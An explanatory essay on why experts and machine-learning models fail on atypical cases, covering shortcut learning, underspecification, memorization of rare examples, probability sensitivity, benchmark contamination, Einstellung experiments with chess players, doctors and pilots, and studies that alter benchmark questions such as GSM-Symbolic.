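Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can also produce shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents that could search the web or run code, and added an irrelevant label to some of the factual questions for which searching was useful. The agents later made many unnecessary searches when the label appeared on math problems. A similar label, added in training to math problems for which running code was useful, had almost no effect when it later appeared on factual questions. During training, the agents had improved on the factual questions but hardly at all on math, so they may have learned less from the math problems in general, including the shortcut.

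### Underspecification

Two models with the same average score can fail on different atypical cases, which shortcut learning does not explain. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Seemingly unimportant details, such as the random starting values, then determine which model the developer gets.

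D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the data favor the wrong rule. They mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgment, so any network trained to maximize its score on those images would have used them. Retraining it from different starting values would probably have reproduced the flaw, whereas with underspecification a retrained network may fail on different cases.

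One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic. It depends on the infection rate *β* and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

*β* − 1/*D*.

A rate of 0.3 per day could mean that *β* is 0.8 and *D* is 2, or that *β* is 0.35 and *D* is 20. Both versions fit the early data equally well, so no test on that data could distinguish them. But in an otherwise fully susceptible population, about 8% of people are infected at the peak in the short-infection version and about 58% in the long-infection version.

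D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing with real genetic data. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers they used. The predictors performed similarly on British patients, but their results varied much more on non-British patients. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so the predictor that did best on British patients was little more likely than the others to do best on non-British patients.

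Research on language models gives partial support. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models trained with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. The models' predictions agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. Larger models came back into agreement late in training, but smaller ones never did. In *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), three versions of a model mostly agreed on tests of grammar.

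Models trained the same way can behave alike in one respect and differently in another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a reasoning model three times with different seeds. All three versions reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of responses missing the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer who had trained only one version could have mistaken its rate for a stable property of the method.

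### Rare cases and memorization

Sometimes the training data contain too few atypical cases for a model to learn any rule from them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, starts from the observation that real data have a long tail, in which a few types of example are very common and many others are individually rare but together make up a substantial share. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species in many settings, and a given combination may appear only once.

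For a type that accounts for one in *n* examples, the chance that a training set of *n* examples contains none of it is

(1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ,

which is about 37% when *n* is large. The chance of exactly one example is also about 37%. If the network cannot work out the label of that single example from the others, it has to memorize it. Feldman counts an example as memorized if the model is much more likely to label it correctly when it was in the training data than when it was not.

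Memorizing the only training example of a type can help a model with later cases of that type. But a single example could also be an oddity that will practically never recur, and the training data doesn't show which it is, so the model has to memorize both kinds to get the useful ones. In Feldman's numerical example, with 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. The best possible error rate is about 15%, and a model that didn't memorize these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

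Feldman's theory describes what a model should do with rare examples, but small models may be unable to do it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added invented tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. In small models, each encounter with a rare task changed parameters that common tasks also used, and further training on the common tasks reversed the change before the rare task appeared again. Larger models had enough capacity to learn the common tasks thoroughly. Further training on those tasks then caused few changes, so the models retained what they had learned about the rare tasks.

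Models also learned less when Huang and colleagues gave them the same number of rare examples in larger batches spaced further apart. The theory implies that a small model could keep forgetting some rare tasks no matter how much data it received. Developers can respond by enlarging the model or showing it rare cases more often. The largest models in these experiments were far smaller than today's leading systems, so the results do not show how rare a task must be for those systems to fail to learn it.

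*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites image and text experiments that support Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical data sets. Memorization may also be more useful than Feldman proposed. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of familiar features. An atypical case that combines two rare features the model has already seen may therefore be easier than one with a completely new feature.

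### Sensitivity to probability

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of existing text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that this affects everything the models do, including tasks where probability should not matter. They predicted that accuracy would depend on the probabilities of the task, the correct output and the input.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-4's accuracy depends on how probable the text is, using simple ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, though the task and procedure were the same. The model also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet. On one message with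 a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence about the apocalypse that had nothing to do with the original. The probability of the input affected accuracy less than the probability of the output did.

A model can choose a common answer even when the evidence favors a rarer one. As a rough example, suppose that a model's imperfect decoding favors the correct sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text. By Bayes' rule, the model should then favor the wrong sentence by 5 to 1 (100 divided by 20). The same decoding skill would be more than enough if the correct sentence were the common one.

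Reasoning models reduce the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks. It scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% from the second letter, though it produced far more reasoning text for the second-letter version. On ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

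Current models are much stronger than o1-preview, so these scores are out of date, but training on text still makes models sensitive to frequency. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants, and found that all of them gave lower probability to grammatical sentences with rarer words. This confirms that the premise of McCoy and colleagues' argument still holds, but it doesn't show that newer reasoning models give wrong answers as a result.

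Probability sensitivity is the closest of these theories to the idea of blocked knowledge. GPT-4 could apply the cipher, but often failed to when the correct answer was less probable than a competing sentence. In the extreme form of simplicity bias, a network that has learned only color has no shape rule to block. The models that Wu and colleagues tested usually gave the decisive fact correctly when asked about it separately, so their failures fit displacement by a competing answer better than extreme simplicity bias.

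### When the test is at fault

The explanations so far concern what a model learned, but a high score can also mislead because of the test. The training data may contain the test questions or close equivalents, a problem called contamination. The test set may also come from the same source as the training data.

Fodor describes a comparison in which GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of physics questions from a public collection but only 26% of questions newly generated by a program. Fodor attributes the gap to contamination, though some of it may be because the new questions were harder. Training on test material can raise scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks when three copies of them were added to its training data, compared with 42.5% when a similar amount of clean data was added instead.

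Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for text that matches the benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a developer's report on a family of open models, found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any of its data sources. It acknowledges that the search misses paraphrased or translated questions.

Training data can contain many problems that are worded differently from a test question but have the same underlying solution. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for such problems. They found at least one for 76% of the questions in a competitive programming test and for every question in a basic programming test. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these problems.

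The researchers then trained models on equivalents of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark. At a realistic rate of contamination, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In related experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to similar benchmarks, so the models had apparently learned something about that benchmark's style of question as well as the answers. But some of the comparison benchmarks were a poor match, so the researchers may have missed part of any broader improvement.

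A test set can be free of contamination and still hide brittleness, because developers commonly create the training and test sets by randomly splitting one collection of data. In the pneumonia example, new patients from the same hospitals would have had the same tokens in their scans, so the shortcut would have worked on them too. The score correctly estimates performance at those hospitals and is misleading only when applied to others. Computer-generated questions can have the same problem, because the program that generates them may follow patterns that a model can learn. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier researchers reported dramatic gains from training on generated questions without checking whether the models had learned to reason or had found a shortcut.

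If contamination inflated a model's score, the score should fall on any new set of questions, including typical ones. If the model instead relies on a shortcut, it should keep its score on new typical questions and fail where the cue misleads. Contamination therefore cannot easily explain why models answered the gift-card version of the car-wash question correctly but not the washing version. It could still explain why a model's benchmark score overstated its ability on both typical and atypical cases.

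### Human causes and their machine counterparts

Several of these theories resemble those about human experts, but models and experts learn under different conditions. A language model reads about far more subjects than any person could study, while an expert works on fewer cases and often sees how they turn out. Developers can also retrain a model and distribute the new version to every user at once, while the medical students' misconception about heart failure persisted even though a textbook gave the correct account. But retraining may only reduce errors on the kinds of questions that developers add to the training data, as the narrow gains in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments suggest.

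| Cause in people | Nearest counterpart in models | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reductive bias | Simplicity bias | A cue that is simple for a network, such as a texture or sentence pattern, may not be one a person would use. |
| The Einstellung effect | Sensitivity to probability | An expert's familiar solution has usually worked in practice. An answer may be probable for a model only because people often write it. Reinforcement learning adds feedback from acting, but can also teach shortcuts. |
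| Too little experience of rare cases | The long tail of training data | A model encounters rare cases from many more fields, but may need repeated exposure to retain them. Developers can enlarge the model or add examples. |
| Knowledge partitioning | Shortcuts that tie a sentence pattern to a subject | The bushfire experts gave contradictory answers in different contexts. For a model, a change of grammar within the same context can be enough. |
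| Fractionated expertise behind a good overall rating | Underspecification | Developers can train many versions on identical data and compare them, which is impossible with people. If they release only one, all its users are exposed to the same weaknesses. |
| Coaching for a test | Contamination | A person usually knows about the coaching. A model may train on equivalents of thousands of test questions without its developers noticing. |

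## Laboratory experiments on human experts

Psychologists can test whether people lack the knowledge to solve a problem or have it but are kept from using it by a misleading cue. They pose nearly the same problem with and without the cue. Abraham Luchins demonstrated this method in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. Later researchers looked for similar failures in chess masters, heart specialists, airline pilots and firefighters.

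### Water jugs

Luchins gave people three jugs of known sizes and asked them to measure out a certain amount of water. With jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, one can measure 100 units by filling the largest jug, then pouring off 21 units once and 3 units twice. The first five puzzles all had this kind of solution. The next two did too, but they also had a shorter one. Jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units give 20 units by the practiced method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is also 20. More than 80% of the participants kept to the long method. It gave them the right amount of water, so they had no reason to suspect they had missed a shorter one.

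Only the short method worked on the final puzzle, which required 25 units from jugs of 28, 76 and 3 units. The long method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives 25. *Inflexibility of Experts* reports that 64% of the participants failed this puzzle, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the five introductory puzzles. Since the control group found it easy, nearly all the failures in the first group were cases of blocked knowledge.

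Solving five puzzles does not make anyone an expert. In 1990, the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma tried the same design on chess players. The familiar solution was the smothered mate, which young players learn early. The attacker sacrifices the queen to draw an enemy piece onto the king's escape square, then gives checkmate with a knight. After four problems with this solution, twelve players saw a position that allowed it but also had two shorter wins. Ten missed both. Half the players then practiced one of the shorter wins, and half practiced the other. When the players saw the position again, each group found the win it had practiced and missed the other.

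In another of Saariluoma's experiments, six players saw positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. They chose the familiar solution 67% of the time and the better one 11% of the time. Six other players of matching strength saw similar positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked. They found the better one 69% of the time.

Few of these players were very strong. The two who escaped the trap in the smothered-mate experiment were a master and a grandmaster, which suggested that the best players might be less vulnerable. Saariluoma had also asked players to find checkmate as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to look for another solution.

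### One chess position, with and without the lure

In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested stronger players and gave them unlimited time. They left out the introductory problems because skilled players already know the smothered mate well. In the test position, White could win with the smothered mate in five moves or with a less familiar line in three. They asked players to find the shortest win.

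The researchers measured skill by Elo rating, which has a mean of 1500 among rated players and a standard deviation of 200. The candidate masters, the lowest-ranked of the 34 experts, averaged 2129, about three standard deviations above the mean. Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one black bishop moved to a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move win intact. Twelve other experts, who had seen both solutions, guessed how many players of each rank would find the three-move win in the original position.

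| Rank | Players | Found the three-move win in the original position | Found it after the bishop had moved | Other experts' guess for the original position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | Not needed | None given |
| International master | 6 | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate master | 11 | 0% | 100% | 59% |

All 23 players who had missed the three-move win found it in the second version, which removed the smothered mate. The familiar solution had therefore kept them from seeing a win they were capable of finding. Without the second version, a candidate master's failure could also be explained by the difficulty of the win.

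All 23 participants in this comparison saw the altered position second, so their earlier look at the board may have helped them. Saariluoma avoided this problem by showing the two versions to separate groups, and the gap was also large.

To measure how much the lure impaired the experts, the researchers gave the altered position, without the lure, to 24 weaker players. Of the eight best, who were about two standard deviations above average, 63% found the win, close to the 50% of international masters who found it with the lure present. Of the next eight, 13% found it, compared with 18% of the masters who faced the lure. None of the eight average players found it, and neither did any of the candidate masters who faced the lure. *Inflexibility of Experts* concludes that the lure reduced the experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. This estimate is rough, because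 13% of eight players is one person, and two groups that both score zero may still differ in ability.

The other experts' guesses were far too high. One of them said that "no Master would miss" the shorter win, but nine of the eleven masters missed it. These twelve experts had already seen the answer, which tends to make a problem look easier than it is. People who write exams also know the answers, so they may likewise underestimate how many competent people will get a misleading question wrong.

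### The seconds after the familiar solution

The players thought aloud as they worked. All of them noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. The grandmasters found the three-move win after a median of 7 more seconds. Among the other players who succeeded, the international masters took 9 seconds and the masters took 10. Those who failed gave up after 8 or 9 seconds. The researchers conclude that the successful players did not succeed simply by searching longer.

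But those who failed had stopped early compared with the time players needed to find the win in the altered position. International masters took 23 seconds on average, masters 44 and candidate masters 120, so a candidate master who gave up after 8 seconds had used one fifteenth of the average time. The lure may therefore have kept the better line from coming to mind and also given players a reason to stop looking, since they already had a forced checkmate.

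The experiment cannot distinguish an expert who stopped searching too early from one whose thoughts kept returning to the smothered mate, though the two problems need different remedies. Requiring two more minutes on the problem would help the first expert but might do little for the second. Eye-movement studies later examined the second possibility.

### Ordinary tactics and long-term plans

The smothered mate is unusually memorable, so the researchers ran a second experiment with more ordinary tactics and asked for the best move. Thirty-six new experts had up to five minutes for each of four difficult positions and an easy one. On the difficult ones, the grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92% of the time, the masters 69% and the candidate masters 35%. The same twelve experts as before had predicted 97%, 89% and 73%. Every player who missed a best move found it in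 a version without the familiar alternative.

This time, some players saw the best move immediately, in 50% of attempts in the top group, 25% among masters and 9% among candidate masters. Stronger players also did better when they didn't see it immediately. On the three positions where anyone had seen the best move immediately, 11 of the 12 remaining attempts succeeded in the top group, compared with 13 of 24 among masters and 11 of 32 among candidate masters.

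In most of the positions, the familiar move was good enough, so the trap was arguably harmless. But in one position the familiar move led to a forced loss, and three of the twelve grandmasters and international masters still missed the best move.

In the easy position, all 36 experts found the best move even though the familiar one was available. Fewer than half of the average players did, but the rest all found it once the familiar move was gone. The strength of the Einstellung effect thus depended on how hard the better solution was for the player to find.

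In a third experiment, the lure was a known exception to a standard plan. Twelve specialists in a particular line of play saw three positions in turn. The plan works in the first position but fails in the second, where a bishop stands on a different square. The specialists knew this exception and solved both positions. In the third, the bishop is still on that square, but a knight has also moved, and the plan works again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, while all four masters and all three candidate masters failed.

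Most of the players mentioned the plan and then rejected it. The lure was itself specialist knowledge, an exception that a less experienced player might not have known. Learning the exceptions to a rule can therefore create a new kind of atypical case, in which the exception seems to apply but does not. The evidence for blocked knowledge is weaker here than in the other two experiments, because the researchers did not retest the players on a version of the third position without the misleading bishop. The weaker players may have been unable to work out what difference the knight made.

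### Misleading heart cases

In medicine, the familiar solution is often a common disease, and the atypical case is a patient who appears to have it. Paul Feltovich studied how doctors handle such patients before he described the reductive bias in medical students. In *LCS* (1984), Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues observed twelve people at the University of Minnesota as they diagnosed four children who had congenital heart disease, a heart defect present from birth. LCS stands for "logical competitor set", a group of diseases similar enough for a doctor to confuse.

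The cases came from real hospital records. Participants read each file aloud and said what they were thinking as they went through it in a fixed order, from the patient's history through the physical examination and X-ray to the electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Some files followed what the researchers call a garden path, where early findings strongly suggested a common disease but later evidence counted against it.

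The table shows how many people in each group reached the correct diagnosis.

| Group | Heart patients each had been responsible for | Straightforward case | Obstruction below the aortic valve | Lung veins joined to the wrong side of the heart | Closed valve to the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 students | 25–30 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 trainees | about 150 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 senior fellows | about 400 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
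| 2 faculty members | 5,000–10,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Everyone diagnosed the straightforward case correctly, including students who had just finished a six-week course. All four groups would have earned full marks on an exam of such cases. On the other three cases, the students got 1 of 12 diagnoses right, and the faculty members got 5 of 6.

In the first difficult case, the patient had an obstruction of blood flow out of the heart. Such obstructions are usually at the aortic valve, but this patient had a rarer form just below it. A vibration and a murmur suggested the common form, but that form usually also produces a click, which was absent here. Eight of the twelve participants still diagnosed the common form.

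Six of those eight never considered the rarer form. When interviewed afterward, all six could describe it. This looks like blocked knowledge, although a person who can describe a disease may still be unable to recognize it in a patient. The chess experiments had a stronger test, because players had to find the solution in a nearly identical position.

False beliefs also contributed. A student and a trainee noticed the missing click and hesitated. They apparently believed that an enlarged aorta causes the click, but the tight valve causes both the click and the enlargement. When the X-ray showed an enlarged aorta, they stopped worrying about the missing click. Their introductory textbook had stated or strongly implied this mistaken explanation.

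In the second difficult case, all the veins from the lungs led to the wrong side of the heart. The heart sounds suggested a hole between the upper chambers, which is far more common. An unusual shadow on the X-ray then pointed to a milder condition in which only some of the veins are misplaced. The patient's skin was slightly blue, which counted against both alternatives. The two senior fellows recognized that the color did not fit the milder condition but still diagnosed that condition. One trainee considered the right disease but rejected it because she believed it could not occur in a five-year-old.

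Several participants thought of the milder condition but never of the full one, even though the names of the two diseases differ only in the words "partial" and "total". Feltovich and colleagues suggest that the standard classification was responsible. It separates the two diseases because it divides heart diseases by whether they turn the skin blue. The faculty members seemed to have formed an additional category that includes both, diseases that send too much blood through the right side of the heart.

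In the third difficult case, the trainees' textbook rule was too simple. It separates two diseases by the direction in which electrical activity travels through the heart, measured as an angle. The baby's reading of 50 degrees technically pointed to the wrong disease, and three of the four trainees chose that diagnosis. The experts said afterward that they would want a reading near zero or below before choosing it. They had learned a more precise version of the rule from experience. However, one of the two faculty members also got the case wrong, choosing a third disease.

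The two faculty members guarded against misleading evidence in different ways. One named several similar diseases as soon as a strong clue appeared and compared them as further findings came in. The other concentrated on the most likely disease but widened the search when something did not fit. This doctor assumed the common valve disease "until proved otherwise", then turned to the rarer forms after reading in the next line of the file that there was no click. The second method is faster, but it works only if the doctor knows exactly which findings rule out the first choice.

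The study had twelve participants, all from one medical school, so the figures for each group are only suggestive. The senior fellows did worse than the less experienced trainees on two of the cases, but this could easily be chance when a group has two members.

### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Airline pilots usually practice emergencies in much the same way each time. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a 2013 experiment that tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, conducted it with the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. All 18 pilots responded correctly every time when the emergencies matched those in training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in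 ways they had not practiced.

The first result shows that the pilots knew the correct responses. Geven's explanation is that routine drills don't train pilots to recognize an emergency, since they already know what is coming. A pilot may then know exactly what to do about an engine failure but be unable to identify one that begins in an unusual way. If Geven is right, the pilots failed to respond correctly only because they didn't recognize the emergency.

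Surprise may also have contributed, since only the practiced emergencies were predictable, and Williams noticed that some pilots became flustered. The summary gives no error rates, so it shows that performance fell but not by how much. Casner advised airlines to vary the drills and sometimes take pilots by surprise.

In their bushfire experiments, Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000, *Knowledge partitioning*) found that experts' predictions depended on presentation in a different way. Expert firefighters usually predicted accurately how fires would spread, but they made large errors when the two main factors pointed in opposite directions. Wind and slope, for example, can conflict because fire tends to move with the wind and to climb. A rule that relies on one factor works only when the two agree.

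The contradictory expert predictions that suggested the idea of knowledge partitioning came from a second experiment. The experts were right in one context and wrong in another that was just as much a part of their work. Like the altered chess position, their correct answers show that they had the necessary knowledge. The novices' predictions did not depend on the context, so in this respect expertise had introduced an inconsistency.

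### Experts outside their own domain

Some of the best-known evidence that experts can be inflexible comes from slightly altered versions of tasks they had mastered. In 1989, the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. Changes to the game's underlying structure disrupted experts more than novices, while novices had more trouble with changes to its appearance. *Expertise as mental set*, a 1998 paper by the psychologist Jennifer Wiley, mentions a new bidding procedure as the change experts had more trouble adapting to.

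Although the experts' performance dropped more, they still played the altered game better than the novices did. For example, a player who falls from 90 points to 70 loses more than one who falls from 40 to 35, but remains far ahead. The larger drop is evidence that expert skill depended on the old rules, although strong players also have more points to lose.

Other studies tested experts on tasks further from their usual work. Wiley gave people word puzzles in which they had to find a link between unrelated words, and those who knew a lot about baseball did worse when their knowledge suggested a wrong answer. Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt found that waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container, but a later, more controlled study found that people with experience of handling liquids did better.

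*Inflexibility of Experts* objects that none of these experiments tested experts in their own domain. Knowing baseball does not make someone an expert at word puzzles, and carrying drinks is a different task from judging angles. On this view, bridge with new rules is a new game. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes the lack of transfer between domains as one of the main findings about expertise. We should therefore expect even a very flexible expert to fail outside their domain.

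Buckwalter (2016), in *Intuition Fail*, lists restriction to a domain among four well-documented ways genuine experts fail, along with poor prediction, bias and glossing over details. But a skill can be narrow without being brittle. A surgeon's skill is narrow if it doesn't help her play the piano, and brittle if it fails when a patient's anatomy is slightly unusual.

Kilov partly answers the objection by noting that a domain can remain the same domain when its rules change, as chess has over the centuries. This is a reasonable defense of the bridge study, since bidding is only one part of the game, but it does not apply to the studies of word puzzles and tilted glasses. Those two studies are poor evidence about experts, especially the tilted-glass study, which a later result contradicted.

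The case for brittleness does not depend on the other experiments, because they stayed within the participants' own fields. The chess players saw chess positions under the normal rules. The doctors diagnosed real patients with diseases they had studied, the pilots faced emergencies from their training, and the firefighters predicted bushfires.

### How far skill protects against the trap

In chess, vulnerability fell steadily as rank rose. For a rating 100 Elo points lower, the estimated odds of success (the chance of finding the better solution divided by the chance of missing it) were lower by a factor of 3.67 in the smothered-mate experiment and 1.82 in the second experiment. Search times were equal, so it is unlikely that the weaker experts simply tried less hard.

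The grandmasters' six successes out of six are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. The researchers' statistical model gives a typical grandmaster only a 64% chance of finding the three-move win.

It is also unclear whether the best players resist a lure better or find the better solution more easily. International masters solved the altered position about five times as fast as candidate masters, so they would have had an advantage in a short search even if the lure distracted everyone equally. The easy position also suggests the second explanation, because its lure misled average players but no experts. A lure may mislead stronger players only when the problem is harder, which would fit the positions on which some of the strongest players did fail.

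In two of the other experiments, experience was a disadvantage. Luchins's participants would have done better on the last puzzle without practice, and only the experts among Lewandowsky and Kirsner's participants contradicted themselves when the context changed. The difference may lie in what people practiced. Luchins's participants had used one method five times in a row, whereas a grandmaster has seen both common and rare winning patterns in many different games. Saariluoma's players found whichever win they had just rehearsed, which shows that narrow practice can misdirect even people with broad experience.

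This explanation agrees with Spiro and colleagues' argument that learners need varied cases, but none of these experiments separated the effect of more experience from the effect of more varied experience. Flexibility may also be easier to develop in chess, because the rules stay fixed and a bad move often brings a visible penalty.

Experiments designed around a trap cannot show how often experts meet one in practice. As one indication, *Inflexibility of Experts* cites Singley and Anderson's finding that mistakes of this type made up most errors by expert users of text-editing software. Resistance to the trap also appeared only at a very high rank. Candidate masters were three standard deviations above the average rated player, yet none of them found the three-move win. If other fields are similar, a professional can be far better than most colleagues and still be easy to mislead.

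## Experiments that alter benchmark questions

The chess researchers moved one bishop and asked the players again to learn why they had missed a win. Researchers can test a language model in the same way by changing one thing in a benchmark question it answers correctly and comparing the answers. This is easier with models than with people because a model can answer thousands of altered questions in a day. It also starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so seeing the original first does not help it with the altered version.

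### What a drop in the score means

Some edits, such as adding a typo or renaming a character, leave the correct answer unchanged, so the model's answer should stay the same. If scores fall after such an edit, the model may have relied on something irrelevant, such as wording it saw in training. Other edits change the correct answer, such as replacing the gift card with a dirty car in the walk-or-drive question. A model that repeats its old answer after such an edit has missed the new detail or given it too little weight.

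A thorough test needs both edits that preserve the answer and edits that change it, because a model that ignores a detail will pass every answer-preserving edit to that detail and fail every answer-changing one. A model that overreacts to small changes will tend to do the opposite.

Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to brittleness. The edit may make the question harder, for example by introducing larger numbers. Altering only questions that the model got right also tends to lower the score if the model is inconsistent. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of correctly answering any question of a certain type, so it gets about 80 out of 100 right. If researchers then alter only those 80, it will get about 64 of them right even if the edit makes no difference, and its score on them will fall from 100% to about 80%. Researchers can avoid this by also altering the questions the model got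 wrong.

### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tests models on altered questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems. The researchers turned 100 questions into templates that keep the story and the steps of the solution but let a program change the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question and gave all 5,000 to 25 models. They also wrote harder versions with extra steps, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

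| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered most models' scores by a few points, and some small models' scores by more. Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesized that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

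Other researchers have questioned whether many of these drops are real. A score on 100 questions is only an estimate of the model's ability, with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. For Gemma 2 27B, with 92% on 100 questions, this is 2.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 5.3 points either way. Its drop of 3.7 points lies within that margin. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact. They acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under an alternative test that treats both scores as estimates. Nor does it settle the matter that so many models did worse, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model would tend to drop.

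In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of the open-weight models. They modelled the difficulty of each template separately, so that each original question was compared with its own variants. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, though chance alone would produce about one.

They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. Once they accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In those models, the effect may reflect difficulty with large-number arithmetic rather than the weakness the experiment was designed to detect.

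The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2 stopped losing points when it could write a short program and have a computer do the arithmetic. Gemma 2B, a very small model, stopped losing points when the worked examples in the prompt listed all the quantities before the solution, which suggests that it had trouble keeping track of them. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

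The other 12 models may still have been affected, because with only 100 templates, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance. All 20 models are also small by current standards, with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The experiment on names and numbers is therefore weak evidence that language models in general are brittle, but it doesn't show that they are robust.

### An irrelevant clause as a lure

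The irrelevant clauses had much larger effects. Chance cannot explain these effects, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine them. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185. In another question, o1-preview adjusted the cost of a purchase for a 10% change in prices since last year, although the purchase was made at today's prices.

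The extra clause does not change the correct answer, but it can mislead a model into using an irrelevant number. School problems rarely mention a number that the solution doesn't need, so using every number usually works. The table suggests that an irrelevant clause does more harm than added difficulty. With two more relevant clauses, which require extra work, o1-preview still scored 94%, but one irrelevant clause reduced its score to 77.4%.

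Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight solved versions of the same question, with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause. The models only needed to repeat the correct procedure from these examples. Several still did about as badly as before, which resembles blocked knowledge, but some of the weaker models improved considerably.

Some questions in this set are less fair than others. One asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each. A reader could reasonably exclude the donated items from the calculation, as o1-preview and o1-mini did. Without human scores on the same questions, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from such wording.

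### Typos, stray characters and paraphrases

Models can also be sensitive to edits that contain no lure. Fodor describes a study in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested many such answer-preserving edits on existing benchmarks. Some introduce typos, drop small words or insert extra spaces. Others put five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the question, add context such as a persona or an emotional appeal, or use GPT-4o to paraphrase the question.

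The table gives the average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks and then, for each type of edit, the largest drop in percentage points that any one edit caused.

| Model | Unaltered score | Damaged words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
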